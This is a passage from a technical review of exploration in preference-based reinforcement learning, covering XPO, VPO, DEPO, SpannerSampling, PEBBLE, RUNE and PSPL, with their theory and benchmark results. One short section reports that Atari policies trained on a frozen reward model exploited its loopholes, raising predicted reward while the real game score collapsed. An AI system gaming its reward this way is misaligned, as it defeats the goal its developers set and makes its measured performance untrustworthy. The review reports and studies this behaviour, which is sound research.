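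Another model, trained from the same starting point with a simpler kind of exploration, did about as well as XPO. It used the best and worst of eight replies to each prompt as a training pair, and scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. XPO used only two replies per prompt.

The published version leaves out the experiments and describes the paper's focus as "purely theoretical", though it still calls XPO highly practical.

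### Later tests

Chen and colleagues later compared XPO with online DPO when they tested SE-POPO. XPO scored about two points higher on AlpacaEval, as in the original experiment, but slightly lower on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations (8.21 against 8.28). XPO's replies were about 4% longer than online DPO's. Chen and colleagues suggest that the bonus itself encourages length, since it rewards lowering the probability of the sampled replies.

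Li and colleagues compared XPO with DPO on two models, measuring each method's win rate against the starting model. With Mistral, the win rate was 79.7% for XPO and 78.4% for DPO, but with Llama 3 it was 72.4% for XPO and 73.1% for DPO. XPO's average reward was slightly higher than DPO's on both models.

Three rounds may be too few for exploration to help. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) criticises earlier experiments on this point and reports a test with many more rounds, using Pythia models trained to summarise posts. XPO finished slightly ahead of passive online DPO with the 1-billion-parameter model, but behind it with the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. The paper's own method beat passive sampling at all three sizes. It trains several reward models, picks one at random to choose the first answer, and chooses the second so that the models' predictions of which answer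 would win vary most. Some of its advantage came from extra training on labels from those reward models, but a version without most of that training also beat passive sampling.

A closely related method, SELM, appeared in the same week as XPO, and Li and colleagues note that the two use the same bonus in practice. In *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, SELM scored 24.3 on AlpacaEval with Zephyr and 34.7 with Llama 3, while online DPO scored 22.2 and 33.2. The paper's count-based bonus scored 26.9 with Zephyr and 35.5 with Llama 3. Li and Yan group XPO and SELM with a third method, VPO, whose bonus can direct comparisons to the wrong pairs, as the next section explains.

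These results suggest that the bonus gives a small improvement at best on ordinary chat prompts. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts a large benefit only when good answers are rare under the reference policy. A chat model may already give good replies to most prompts fairly often.

Li and colleagues tested the rare case more directly, with three bonuses of their own. They took 17,000 mathematics problems and removed the 5,000 that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. They then trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, using a program to check correctness. On three mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with plain DPO solved an average of 56.9% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts, while the models trained with the bonuses solved between 61.9% and 62.8%. This gain is larger than most of those on chat, but the benchmark problems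 were not filtered for difficulty in the way the training problems were.

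## Where exploration bonuses fail, and what they cost to compute

An exploration bonus can make a policy worse than it was before training. Li and Yan proved this for value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), which Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. VPO fits a reward by maximising

log-likelihood of the comparisons + α · (highest regularised value achievable under that reward).

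Adding 100 to every reward would raise the second term by 100α without changing the fit, so Mei and colleagues rule this out by requiring the rewards to average zero under a chosen calibration policy. The bonus then measures how much the best policy could beat the calibration policy by, after the KL penalty. XPO's bonus is the special case where the calibration policy is the reference policy. Changing the formula's plus sign to a minus gives a pessimistic method for fixed datasets.

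### Comparing the wrong pair

Li and Yan's example has three answers with rewards 1, 0 and 0. Each answer has probability 1/3 under the reference policy, and the best answer has probability above 1/2 under the calibration policy. The learner starts from the reference policy, draws both answers in each pair from its current policy, and fits rewards between 0 and r_max.

With probability 4/9, the first pair doesn't include the best answer. The data then contain nothing about that answer, so the bonus alone determines its score. Because the calibration policy mostly gives the best answer, the bonus is largest when that answer has a score of 0 and one of the worthless answers has a score of r_max. The new policy gives the best answer with probability at most

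1/(2 + exp(r_max/β)).

The next pair therefore almost certainly contains only worthless answers too. The learner keeps comparing these answers with each other, even though its estimate of how they compare with the best answer is uncertain.

Proposition 1 applies when r_max/β is at least 3. For any positive α, it guarantees that, with probability at least 4/(9e), or about 16%, the suboptimality gap is at least 1/2 from round 2 through round exp(r_max/β)/2. With r_max = 1, that is about 11,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 2.6 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. At β = 0.1, the gap is in fact at least 0.93, so the stuck policy earns almost nothing, less than the 1/3 earned by the reference policy.

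The failure depends on an unlucky start. If the learner collected ten comparisons before its first update, the chance that none of them included the best answer would be only 0.03%. Drawing the second answer from the calibration policy would also help, because the learner would soon see the best answer beat a worthless one. But a fixed opponent causes other problems when it is poor, so Li and Yan's algorithm compares successive policies instead. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* uses the same pairing.

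### A bonus that has no effect

Li and colleagues, whose bonuses helped on hard mathematics problems, make a broader criticism. They argue that a bonus should raise an answer's probability more strongly the less often the learner has sampled that answer. If π_s is the policy that produced the data, their optimism condition is

∂/∂π_s(a) [ ∂(bonus)/∂π(a) ] < 0.

They use the reference policy as a stand-in for π_s, since the true mixture of past policies is hard to calculate.

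They prove that the highest achievable value fails this condition under a KL penalty, and that adding it to the objective produces the same policies as using no bonus. This happens because a learner can increase the bonus indefinitely by changing the free constant in the rewards, without exploring anything.

Mei and colleagues' calibration closes this loophole, so the proof doesn't apply to VPO as they define it. Li and colleagues accept that VPO, XPO and SELM, as implemented, are special cases of their own corrected bonus. They attribute this to approximations in the implementations, but calibration is part of VPO's definition.

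The criticism applies more strongly to penalties other than KL. Li and colleagues study a family of penalties that includes KL, the Hellinger distance and forward KL, which is KL with the two policies swapped. Under the last two, the uncorrected bonus most strongly encourages answers that the reference policy already gives often.

Their repair, the general exploratory bonus, averages a function over the reference policy's answers. The function falls as the new policy's probability π(a) rises. Under a KL penalty, the three versions they test use −π(a), 1/π(a) and arctanh(1 − π(a)). The first pushes each answer's probability down in proportion to how often the reference policy gives that answer. In the two-answer example at β = 0.02, it pushes the common answer down about 517 times as hard as the rare one, so probability moves to the rare answer.

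The table shows win rates against the starting model after three rounds of training on general chat prompts.

| Model and penalty | Online DPO | Uncorrected bonus | Three corrected bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, KL | 78.4% | 78.4% | 79.7–81.0% |
| Mistral, Hellinger | 72.7% | 71.5% | 74.0–75.7% |
| Mistral, forward KL | 51.1% | 47.5% | 51.7–52.8% |
| Llama 3, KL | 73.1% | 73.1% | 74.3–75.0% |
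| Llama 3, Hellinger | 71.1% | 68.2% | 71.7–73.3% |
| Llama 3, forward KL | 67.4% | 68.0% | 67.7–68.9% |

The corrected bonuses beat online DPO in every row of the results table, usually by one to three points. The uncorrected bonus did worse than online DPO in three of the four rows without a KL penalty. On AlpacaEval, with Llama 3 and a KL penalty, two of the corrected versions scored higher than online DPO (28.3 and 26.1, against 25.7) and the third scored lower (24.9). The answers became only slightly more varied, with the share of distinct four-word sequences rising from 84.2% to at most 84.5%.

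The optimism condition also treats rare answers as uncertain. Even after a thousand comparisons have shown that a rare answer is poor, the corrected bonus favours it as much as before, and only the DPO loss counteracts the bonus.

### Keeping track of past comparisons

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a bonus that takes account of which comparisons the learner already has. Their method, DEPO, describes each answer by 512 numbers taken from the internal state of a frozen language model. It describes a comparison by the difference ψ between the two answers' numbers, and keeps a running total

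V = λI + Σ ψψᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The uncertainty allowance for a new pair is proportional to √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ). Suppose λ is 1 and ψ has length 1. If 99 earlier pairs differed in the same direction as the new one, the square root is 0.1, and if none did, it is 1. DEPO adds the allowance to the predicted difference in reward, and the bonus is the resulting chance that the policy's answer beats its opponent's. SE-POPO, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses the same bonus without the allowance.

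Zhang and colleagues measure regret in win probability. Their general bound has an exploration term of

exp(O(S)) · d · √T,

where d is the number of features and S limits the size of the reward weights. If the comparisons vary by at least γ in every direction, they replace d · √T with √(dT/γ), plus a term that doesn't grow with T, and present this as an improvement. Under their own assumptions it can't be one. Since ψ has length at most 1, its variation over all d directions adds up to at most 1, so γ is at most 1/d. That makes √(dT/γ) at least d · √T.

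DEPO did better in experiments. Llama 3 scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval after three rounds of training with DEPO, 1.5 points more than with SE-POPO, the best earlier method tested. Zhang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems, treating the program that passed more tests as the preferred one. The model solved 62.5% of easy problems, 18.8% of medium ones and 9.7% of hard ones with DEPO, compared with 57.6%, 14.5% and 8.7% with online DPO.

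It is unclear whether the uncertainty allowance produced these gains. With the chosen settings, it is about 0.02 for a typical pair. In the training objective as published, it only changes the slope of a logistic curve, which alters the strength of the bonus for such a pair by at most 2%. The evidence that DEPO collected more varied comparisons is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues report that the effective dimension is 81% of the maximum and that ten directions account for 59% of the variation, but with 512 dimensions, the second figure would limit the first to about 6%.

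Exploration can also help when no reward explains the preferences. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that a learner relying on its own randomness to explore can have regret that depends exponentially on the KL parameter. Searching for opponents that expose poorly covered comparisons removes this dependence. A practical version that approximates some of the theoretical steps beat its baselines on Llama 3 with the same amount of compute.

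### Labels and samples

Most of these guarantees bound the number of comparisons but not the computation needed to find the policy the theory requires. For example, Jia (2026) proves in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* that a method that seeks out uncertain pairs needs on the order of d²/ε² comparisons, apart from a factor for the flatness of the Bradley–Terry curve. Jia acknowledges that the optimisation in each round is generally intractable for neural networks, and uses an approximation instead.

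In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) distinguish the number of samples, which are answers the learner draws from the model, from the number of labels, which are answers whose reward it asks for. Online DPO labels every answer it draws, so the two numbers are equal. A learner that draws a thousand answers and labels only two mostly uses computing time rather than labels.

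In this framework, an answer's reward is a weighted sum of d features. The learner doesn't know the weights and sees an answer's features only after drawing it. It may draw answers from the reference policy or from any policy that would be optimal for some choice of weights. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all answers, of the optimal policy's probability to the reference policy's, and it never exceeds exp(R_max/β).

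Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm in this framework needs roughly min(C, exp(R_max/β)) samples. For R_max = 1, the exact theorem gives an algorithm two options. It can label at least an eighth as many answers as there are possible answers, which is hopeless for a language model. Otherwise the number of samples it draws must be at least of order

min(exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C).

The first term no longer matters once d reaches 1/β³, which is 1,000 features at β = 0.1.

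The proof uses a problem with one good answer, whose features point in an unknown direction. Every other answer is useless and has all-zero features. At β = 0.1, the reference policy gives the good answer once in 148 attempts. Guessing weights and drawing from the corresponding policy usually helps little. In 1,000 dimensions, a random guess typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with the unknown direction, which changes the good answer's odds by a factor of about 1.4, whereas the right weights would multiply them by 22,000. The learner therefore does better to draw about 148 answers from the reference policy. At β = 0.02, with 125,000 features, the same construction requires about 72 billion samples.

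The theorem assumes numerical rewards, but it also applies to comparisons, because anyone who knows two rewards can simulate the judge's choice between them.

XPO found the better of two answers after a single round, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. The learner had only two candidate policies, and whoever supplied them had already found one that almost always gave the better answer.

### Why a new training objective is not enough

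A bonus like XPO's changes the objective, and the learner then labels whatever answers the resulting policy produces. Foster and colleagues call an algorithm proper if, like XPO, it draws every labelled answer from a policy in its class. They prove that no proper algorithm can keep both its number of labels and its running time reasonable on every problem. A reasonable number of labels is polynomial in d, 1/β and the required accuracy, and a reasonable running time may even be polynomial in exp(1/β).

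The proof turns a hard logic puzzle into a learning problem. Each answer corresponds to a clause of the puzzle, and each choice of weights corresponds to setting the puzzle's variables to true or false. A policy gives a useless answer almost every time unless its weights satisfy many clauses, so finding a policy that explores well amounts to solving the puzzle. The theorem relies on the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a widely used but unproven conjecture that solving such puzzles takes exponential time, even with randomised algorithms.

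XPO needs few labels, but its optimisation problem is intractable in the worst case. A developer can still run gradient descent on the objective, as in the experiments, but this is not guaranteed to find the policy that the theorem on the number of labels requires.

### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues avoid this obstacle by choosing which samples to label. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, starts by building a small set of informative pairs, called a spanner:

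1. Take a prompt and draw pairs of answers from the reference policy.
2. For each pair, calculate how uncertain the difference in reward is, given the pairs already kept. The formula is the same square root that DEPO uses.
3. Discard pairs with low uncertainty without labelling them. When a pair exceeds the threshold, label both answers, keep them and go on to the next prompt.

Each kept pair reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs, so the number kept stays limited however many the algorithm draws. The algorithm then improves its policy:

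4. Fit the weights to all the labels so far.
5. Take a new prompt and draw one answer from the reference policy, to serve as the opponent.
6. Draw further answers from the reference policy, accepting each with a probability proportional to exp(predicted advantage over the opponent/β), until one is accepted. Treat the advantage as zero if it is too uncertain.
7. Label the accepted answer and the opponent, add them to the data, and return to step 4.

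At the end, the algorithm picks one of the policies from these later rounds at random. Because step 6 sets uncertain advantages to zero, roughly C draws are enough for the search. Otherwise, wrong weights could produce a policy much further from the reference than the optimum is, and the algorithm would reject almost every draw.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of labels is

(R_max²/β) · d²/min(ε, β),

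where ε is the target gap, and the number of samples is C · R_max²/β² times the square of the number of labels. With R_max = 1, ten features, β = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and C = 148, this gives 10,000 labels and about 1.5 trillion samples. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the sample count can be reduced. If C were a thousand times larger, the algorithm would need a thousand times as many samples but no more labels.

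The final policy also takes a lot of compute to run, because each reply requires about C draws from the reference policy. Using comparisons instead of numerical rewards multiplies the number of labels needed by exp(R_max).

### What a bonus can save

Deliberate exploration can reduce the number of labels needed, but the learner must still find an answer that the base model hardly ever gives. In the two-answer example, a learner that discarded pairs of identical answers would avoid nearly all the labeling. It would still have to draw about 1.6 million answers at β = 0.01, which is feasible for short replies, and more than 400 billion at β = 0.005.

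The limit on samples is a worst case, in which the common answers give no hint of the good one. It also applies only if the learner has no other help, such as an example of a good answer written by a person. The saving in labels requires the reward to be a weighted sum of a manageable number of features, which may not hold for a whole neural network.

The learner in this framework also can't see the probabilities that a policy assigns to its answers, although language models provide them. In the hidden-answer example, exact probabilities would reveal the hidden direction one feature at a time, using about 125,000 queries at β = 0.02 instead of 72 billion samples. Foster and colleagues leave open the general case in which the learner can see these probabilities.

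Finally, the limit applies to drawing whole answers. Even if the optimal policy is at most twice as likely as the reference policy to choose any next token, C can reach 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, over 40 tokens. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm that restarts from promising unfinished answers, so the computation it needs depends on the factor of two per token. They describe it as a proof of concept, and it requires that the features of an unfinished answer indicate how promising it is.

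Approximate scores may not be enough to find the right answer efficiently. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) constructs problems where the learner can extend any unfinished answer and check its approximate score. With B choices for each of T tokens, the probability that Q attempts find the hidden answer is at most Q/B^(2T/3). For 60 tokens with two choices each, a billion attempts would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

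## Games and simulated robots, where good behaviour takes many steps

In video games and robot tasks, a learner acts many times in a row, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Judges compare short clips of its behaviour instead of finished answers. They can only judge situations the learner has reached, so if it never gets near the goal, no comparison will show what the goal is worth.

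### What two clips reveal

Christiano and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model to clips by treating a clip's reward as the sum of the rewards of its steps. Suppose two clips have 25 steps each, and every step in one is worth 0.1 more than in the other. The totals differ by 2.5, so the judge prefers the better clip 92% of the time. With one step each, the figure would be 52%. They found that longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame, and settled on clips of one to two seconds. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains simulated robots, reports that with a fixed number of comparisons, the amount of behaviour in each comparison mattered more than which clips the learner chose.

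The total reward for an attempt doesn't show which steps earned it. The reward model has to infer this from many comparisons in which the same situations occur in different combinations. In theory, this need not make learning much harder. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that learns from comparisons of whole attempts and has the same guarantee on how much data it needs as an algorithm that is given each attempt's total reward.

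Clips also leave out what happens next. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to judge only the events they saw, so a move that helps ten seconds later gets no credit for that in a two-second clip. Reinforcement learning can still teach the policy to make that move, because it maximises total reward over time, but only once the reward model has learned that the later event is good.

### Ten choices in a row

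Suppose a learner must choose left or right ten times, and only one sequence of choices reaches the goal. All other sequences earn nothing. A policy that chooses at random reaches the goal once in 1,024 attempts on average. Until it does, every comparison is between two failures, and the judge has no reason to prefer either. If the learner makes 700 comparisons, each between two random attempts, there is a 25% chance that none of the attempts reaches the goal. With twenty choices instead of ten, that chance rises to 99.9%.

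Foster and colleagues' distinction between samples and labels also matters here, because an attempt can reach the goal without being shown to the judge. After 100,000 random attempts at the ten-choice task, about 98 have reached the goal, but only one random pair in 512 includes a successful attempt. With a good rule for choosing clips, the judge could see one much sooner. With twenty choices, there is a 91% chance that none of the 100,000 attempts reached the goal, and then a better rule can't help because there is no successful attempt to choose.

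Seeking unfamiliar situations helps a great deal if mistakes lead back to familiar ones. Suppose a wrong choice ends the attempt, and the learner remembers its mistakes and repeats the choices that took it furthest. It then reaches the goal after five failed attempts on average. But if all 1,024 sequences lead to different places, every place is unfamiliar at first, and a learner that tries each sequence at most once needs about 512 attempts on average to reach the goal.

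The task is also much easier if the people comparing attempts can see progress. When they prefer the attempt that got further, the learner can identify the correct choices one at a time, in order, and never has to find the whole sequence by luck.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested eight simulated robot tasks, such as hopping and running, and seven Atari games. For each robot task, people compared 700 pairs of clips, and the resulting policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, the policies did slightly better than those trained on that reward. Rewards in the robot tasks depended on quantities such as speed and position. Even clumsy clips would usually have differed in reward, so comparisons could be informative before the learner had a rare success.

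The games were harder, and people made 5,500 comparisons for each. With 3,300 comparisons from the program, the learner matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Space Invaders and Breakout, the learner improved substantially but never matched ordinary reinforcement learning. In the driving game Enduro, ordinary reinforcement learning struggled because random driving rarely overtakes another car. Human raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and a learner trained on their choices beat one trained on the true score.

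These learners explored mainly through randomness. A bonus for unpredictable actions kept the robot policies from settling on one behaviour too early, and a quarter of the robot comparisons came from the start of training, when the policy was still untrained.

### Comparisons collected only at the start

In one variation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. This worked badly because the policy later reached situations that the early clips didn't show, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, training sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't score any, which could lead to rallies that repeated the same events endlessly. This is probably because an untrained player loses most points, so the early clips contain many lost points and few won ones.

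Both versions used about the same number of comparisons, so this test isolates the benefit of fresh data better than some of the language-model experiments do.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found a similar failure even with a fully trained reward model. They took the reward model from a successful run, froze it and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In three of the nine games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy exploited loopholes in the reward model, so its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed. They found no persistent exploitation when they kept collecting new comparisons.

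Fresh comparisons on the policy's own behaviour were enough to correct these errors, without any search for novelty.

### Choosing which clips to compare

Christiano and colleagues' standard method kept the one in ten candidate pairs of clips on which three reward models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. They describe it as a crude approximation to the ideal of asking the question whose answer is expected to be most valuable. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice, and went back to choosing at random because the extra reward models slowed training.

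Later results are somewhat better. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) found that choosing uncertain pairs worked better than choosing pairs at random on a four-legged walking robot, but no better on two simpler robots. *LEMUR* found a modest gain.

Uncertain pairs are not always useful, because reward models may disagree about a clip in which the robot hardly moves, and people can't judge such a clip reliably (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Their method, *SENIOR*, favours pairs in which the robot arm clearly moves, and in different directions. *UBP2* (2026) combines uncertainty with the predicted preference to select clips that are both informative and likely to be good. It also ranks pairs from all the learner's past experience instead of a small random batch.

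All these rules choose among clips the learner already has, so none of them can show the judge a goal the learner has never reached.

### Goals that comparisons alone did not reach

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player collects keys and treasure while avoiding traps, is like a much larger version of the ten-choice task. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps. Ibarz and colleagues gave their learner up to 6,800 comparisons from a program that chose the clip with the higher game score. After 50 million steps, the learner had made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or in Private Eye.

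Demonstrations helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge. The learner first imitated recordings of a person playing, then improved through comparisons. Across the games, a fifth of the recordings, typically a single playthrough, was enough for a significant improvement. Like example answers for a language model, demonstrations provide a starting policy that sometimes behaves well.

Human raters tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the policy got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour. By contrast, rewarding progress worked in Enduro, possibly because getting closer to the car ahead leads directly to overtaking it.

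Recent robotics work also often gives the learner more than comparisons between its own attempts. *SPEAR* (2026) describes a circular problem in which informative comparisons require attempts that make different amounts of progress, but producing such attempts requires a reward to guide them. It therefore has an AI model write a rough reward for early training, such as one for approaching and touching an object. The learner switches to the reward learned from comparisons once the rough one stops improving its behaviour. In *OHP-RL* (2026), a person intervenes while a real robot arm is practising, and the method treats each intervention as a preference. It learned three manipulation tasks more efficiently and with less human effort than the methods it was compared with.

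### Varied behaviour before any feedback

PEBBLE, the method of Lee and colleagues, explores before it asks anyone anything. An untrained policy moves at random, so its clips cover few situations and are hard to judge. PEBBLE first trains the policy for 10,000 steps on a substitute reward,

log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among past states).

PEBBLE first rewards the robot for reaching states unlike any it has experienced, so the policy learns varied and coherent movements before comparisons begin. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards of all past experience so that the policy can keep learning from old attempts.

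On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE used 1,400 comparisons to match a policy trained on the true reward with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method used 2,100 comparisons and still fell short of a policy trained on the true reward with its own algorithm. The two methods differ in several ways, so this result doesn't measure the benefit of exploration alone. In a test on the four-legged robot, recalculating old rewards improved PEBBLE's performance significantly, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. The exploration phase also helped the older method on two of the three tasks.

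Lee and colleagues also used 50 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues had used 900, but their robot learned to do backflips repeatedly and land upright each time, which may be harder.

*PB$^2$* (2025) extends this approach by pre-training a population of policies to visit varied states, which gives the judge a wider range of behaviour to compare. At this stage, neither method has any information about what people want. In the ten-choice task, this kind of exploration would work well if mistakes led back to familiar states, but much less well if every sequence of choices led to a new one.

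### Rewarding disagreement

RUNE continues exploring after the comparisons begin, and uses them to decide where to go. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, train three reward models and give the policy

average predicted reward + weight · standard deviation of the predictions.

A bonus rewards the policy for reaching situations where the reward models disagree. The bonus's weight starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training. Predicted rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the bonus never exceeds 0.06 per step. It also shrinks as comparisons bring the models into agreement.

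Liang and colleagues added this bonus to PEBBLE and tested it on six robot-arm tasks, using a program to judge the comparisons. The table shows average success rates over five runs, using the smaller number of comparisons tested on each task.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Close a window | 500 | 86% | 99% |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
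| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |

Both versions chose clips by disagreement, so the difference comes from where the robot went. But some of the gains were measured over very few runs. The standard deviation for PEBBLE on closing a door was 40 percentage points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give, so RUNE's advantage there may be due to a single run. Liang and colleagues also tried three values for how quickly the bonus shrinks and reported the best, which slightly favours RUNE.

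Three other bonuses, which reward unfamiliar or unpredictable states without using the comparisons, also helped PEBBLE learn faster, though less than RUNE did. On the door-opening task, RUNE's reward models ended up closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's.

Ni and colleagues argue that RUNE can waste time on places that are uncertain but irrelevant. They mapped where a robot arm went while learning to lock a door, and found that with RUNE it had not concentrated on the lock. With their own bonus, which favours positions that are common in the comparison data but that the robot has rarely visited, the arm was concentrating on the lock within 200,000 steps. This bonus has the opposite weakness, because it gives little reward for new places that appear in none of the compared clips.

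Ni and colleagues' two additions, the exploration bonus and the clip selection described earlier, raised PEBBLE's average success rate over six robot-arm tasks from 53% to 86%. Adding RUNE instead raised it to 60%. MRN, a different base method, averaged 54% alone, 70% with RUNE and 97% with both additions. Each addition also helped MRN when tested separately, but the combination worked best. Clip selection helped most with locking the door, and exploration helped most with pressing a handle.

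### Following one guess at a time

Posterior sampling explores by acting on random guesses. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, which appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2026, apply it to a learner that starts with a set of old comparisons and can collect new ones. Their method, PSPL, keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and over how the environment responds to actions. It works as follows:

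1. Update the distribution on the old comparisons.
2. Draw two complete guesses from it, each specifying a reward and an environment.
3. Calculate the best policy for each guess, and run each policy once.
4. Ask the rater which attempt was better, update the distribution and return to step 2.

At the end, PSPL returns the best policy for the most probable guess.

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already used pairs of draws in this way. It explains that a learner draws very different policies while it is uncertain, and so explores widely, then draws nearly the same policy each time once it is confident. The approach is related to optimism, and *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a regret bound for a randomised method by showing that its guesses are optimistic often enough.

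The learner follows each guess for a whole attempt, which helps greatly in the ten-choice task. Suppose a wrong choice ends the attempt, so there are eleven possible endings, and the learner knows the layout but has no idea which ending is best. One initial guess in eleven makes the goal look best, and the resulting policy goes straight there. A policy that chose randomly at every step would reach the goal once in 1,024 attempts. But if all 1,024 sequences led to different places, an initial guess would do no better than random choices.

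The main theorem concerns simple regret, the expected shortfall in the final policy's total reward. After K new attempts, apart from constants and logarithms, the bound is

√(δ · S²AH³/K),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. δ is meant to be the probability that the old comparisons fail to identify the best policy, and the formula for it falls exponentially with their number. The theorem assumes that some policy can reach each state at each step.

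The formula for δ depends on the number of old comparisons and the rater's competence, but not on what behaviour the comparisons cover, so the bound can't hold in general. Suppose a perfect rater has compared two options 1,000 times, and a third option is so rare that it never appeared. The version of the theorem for single choices then puts the regret below 10⁻⁵⁰ after one new comparison, although one comparison can't show whether the third option is better. The proof counts every old comparison as evidence about every state the best policy visits. An earlier lemma avoids this error by taking δ as given. If the old data are of little use, δ is close to 1. For 20 states, two actions and 20 steps, the bound then guarantees nothing until about 16,000 attempts, because total reward can't exceed 20 in any case.

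Exact updates are impractical, so Agnihotri and colleagues tested an approximate version of PSPL on two small standard problems. For each guess, the learner refits its model after randomly leaving out about a quarter of the new comparisons and 40% of the old ones, and adding noise to its initial estimates. In RiverSwim, a swimmer must push upstream to reach the larger reward, and in MountainCar, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. PSPL had lower regret than both dueling posterior sampling and an optimistic method, although the optimistic method could not use the 1,000 old comparisons.

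In image generation, with the 50 steps that turn noise into a picture treated as one attempt, PSPL produced higher-scoring images than dueling posterior sampling but took about 6% more training time. The same automatic scorer supplied the new comparisons and measured the final quality.

PSPL also beat DPO and IPO, which learned only from the old comparisons. None of these tests included a greedy learner that collected new comparisons using its single best guess, so they don't show how much of PSPL's advantage comes from deliberate exploration.
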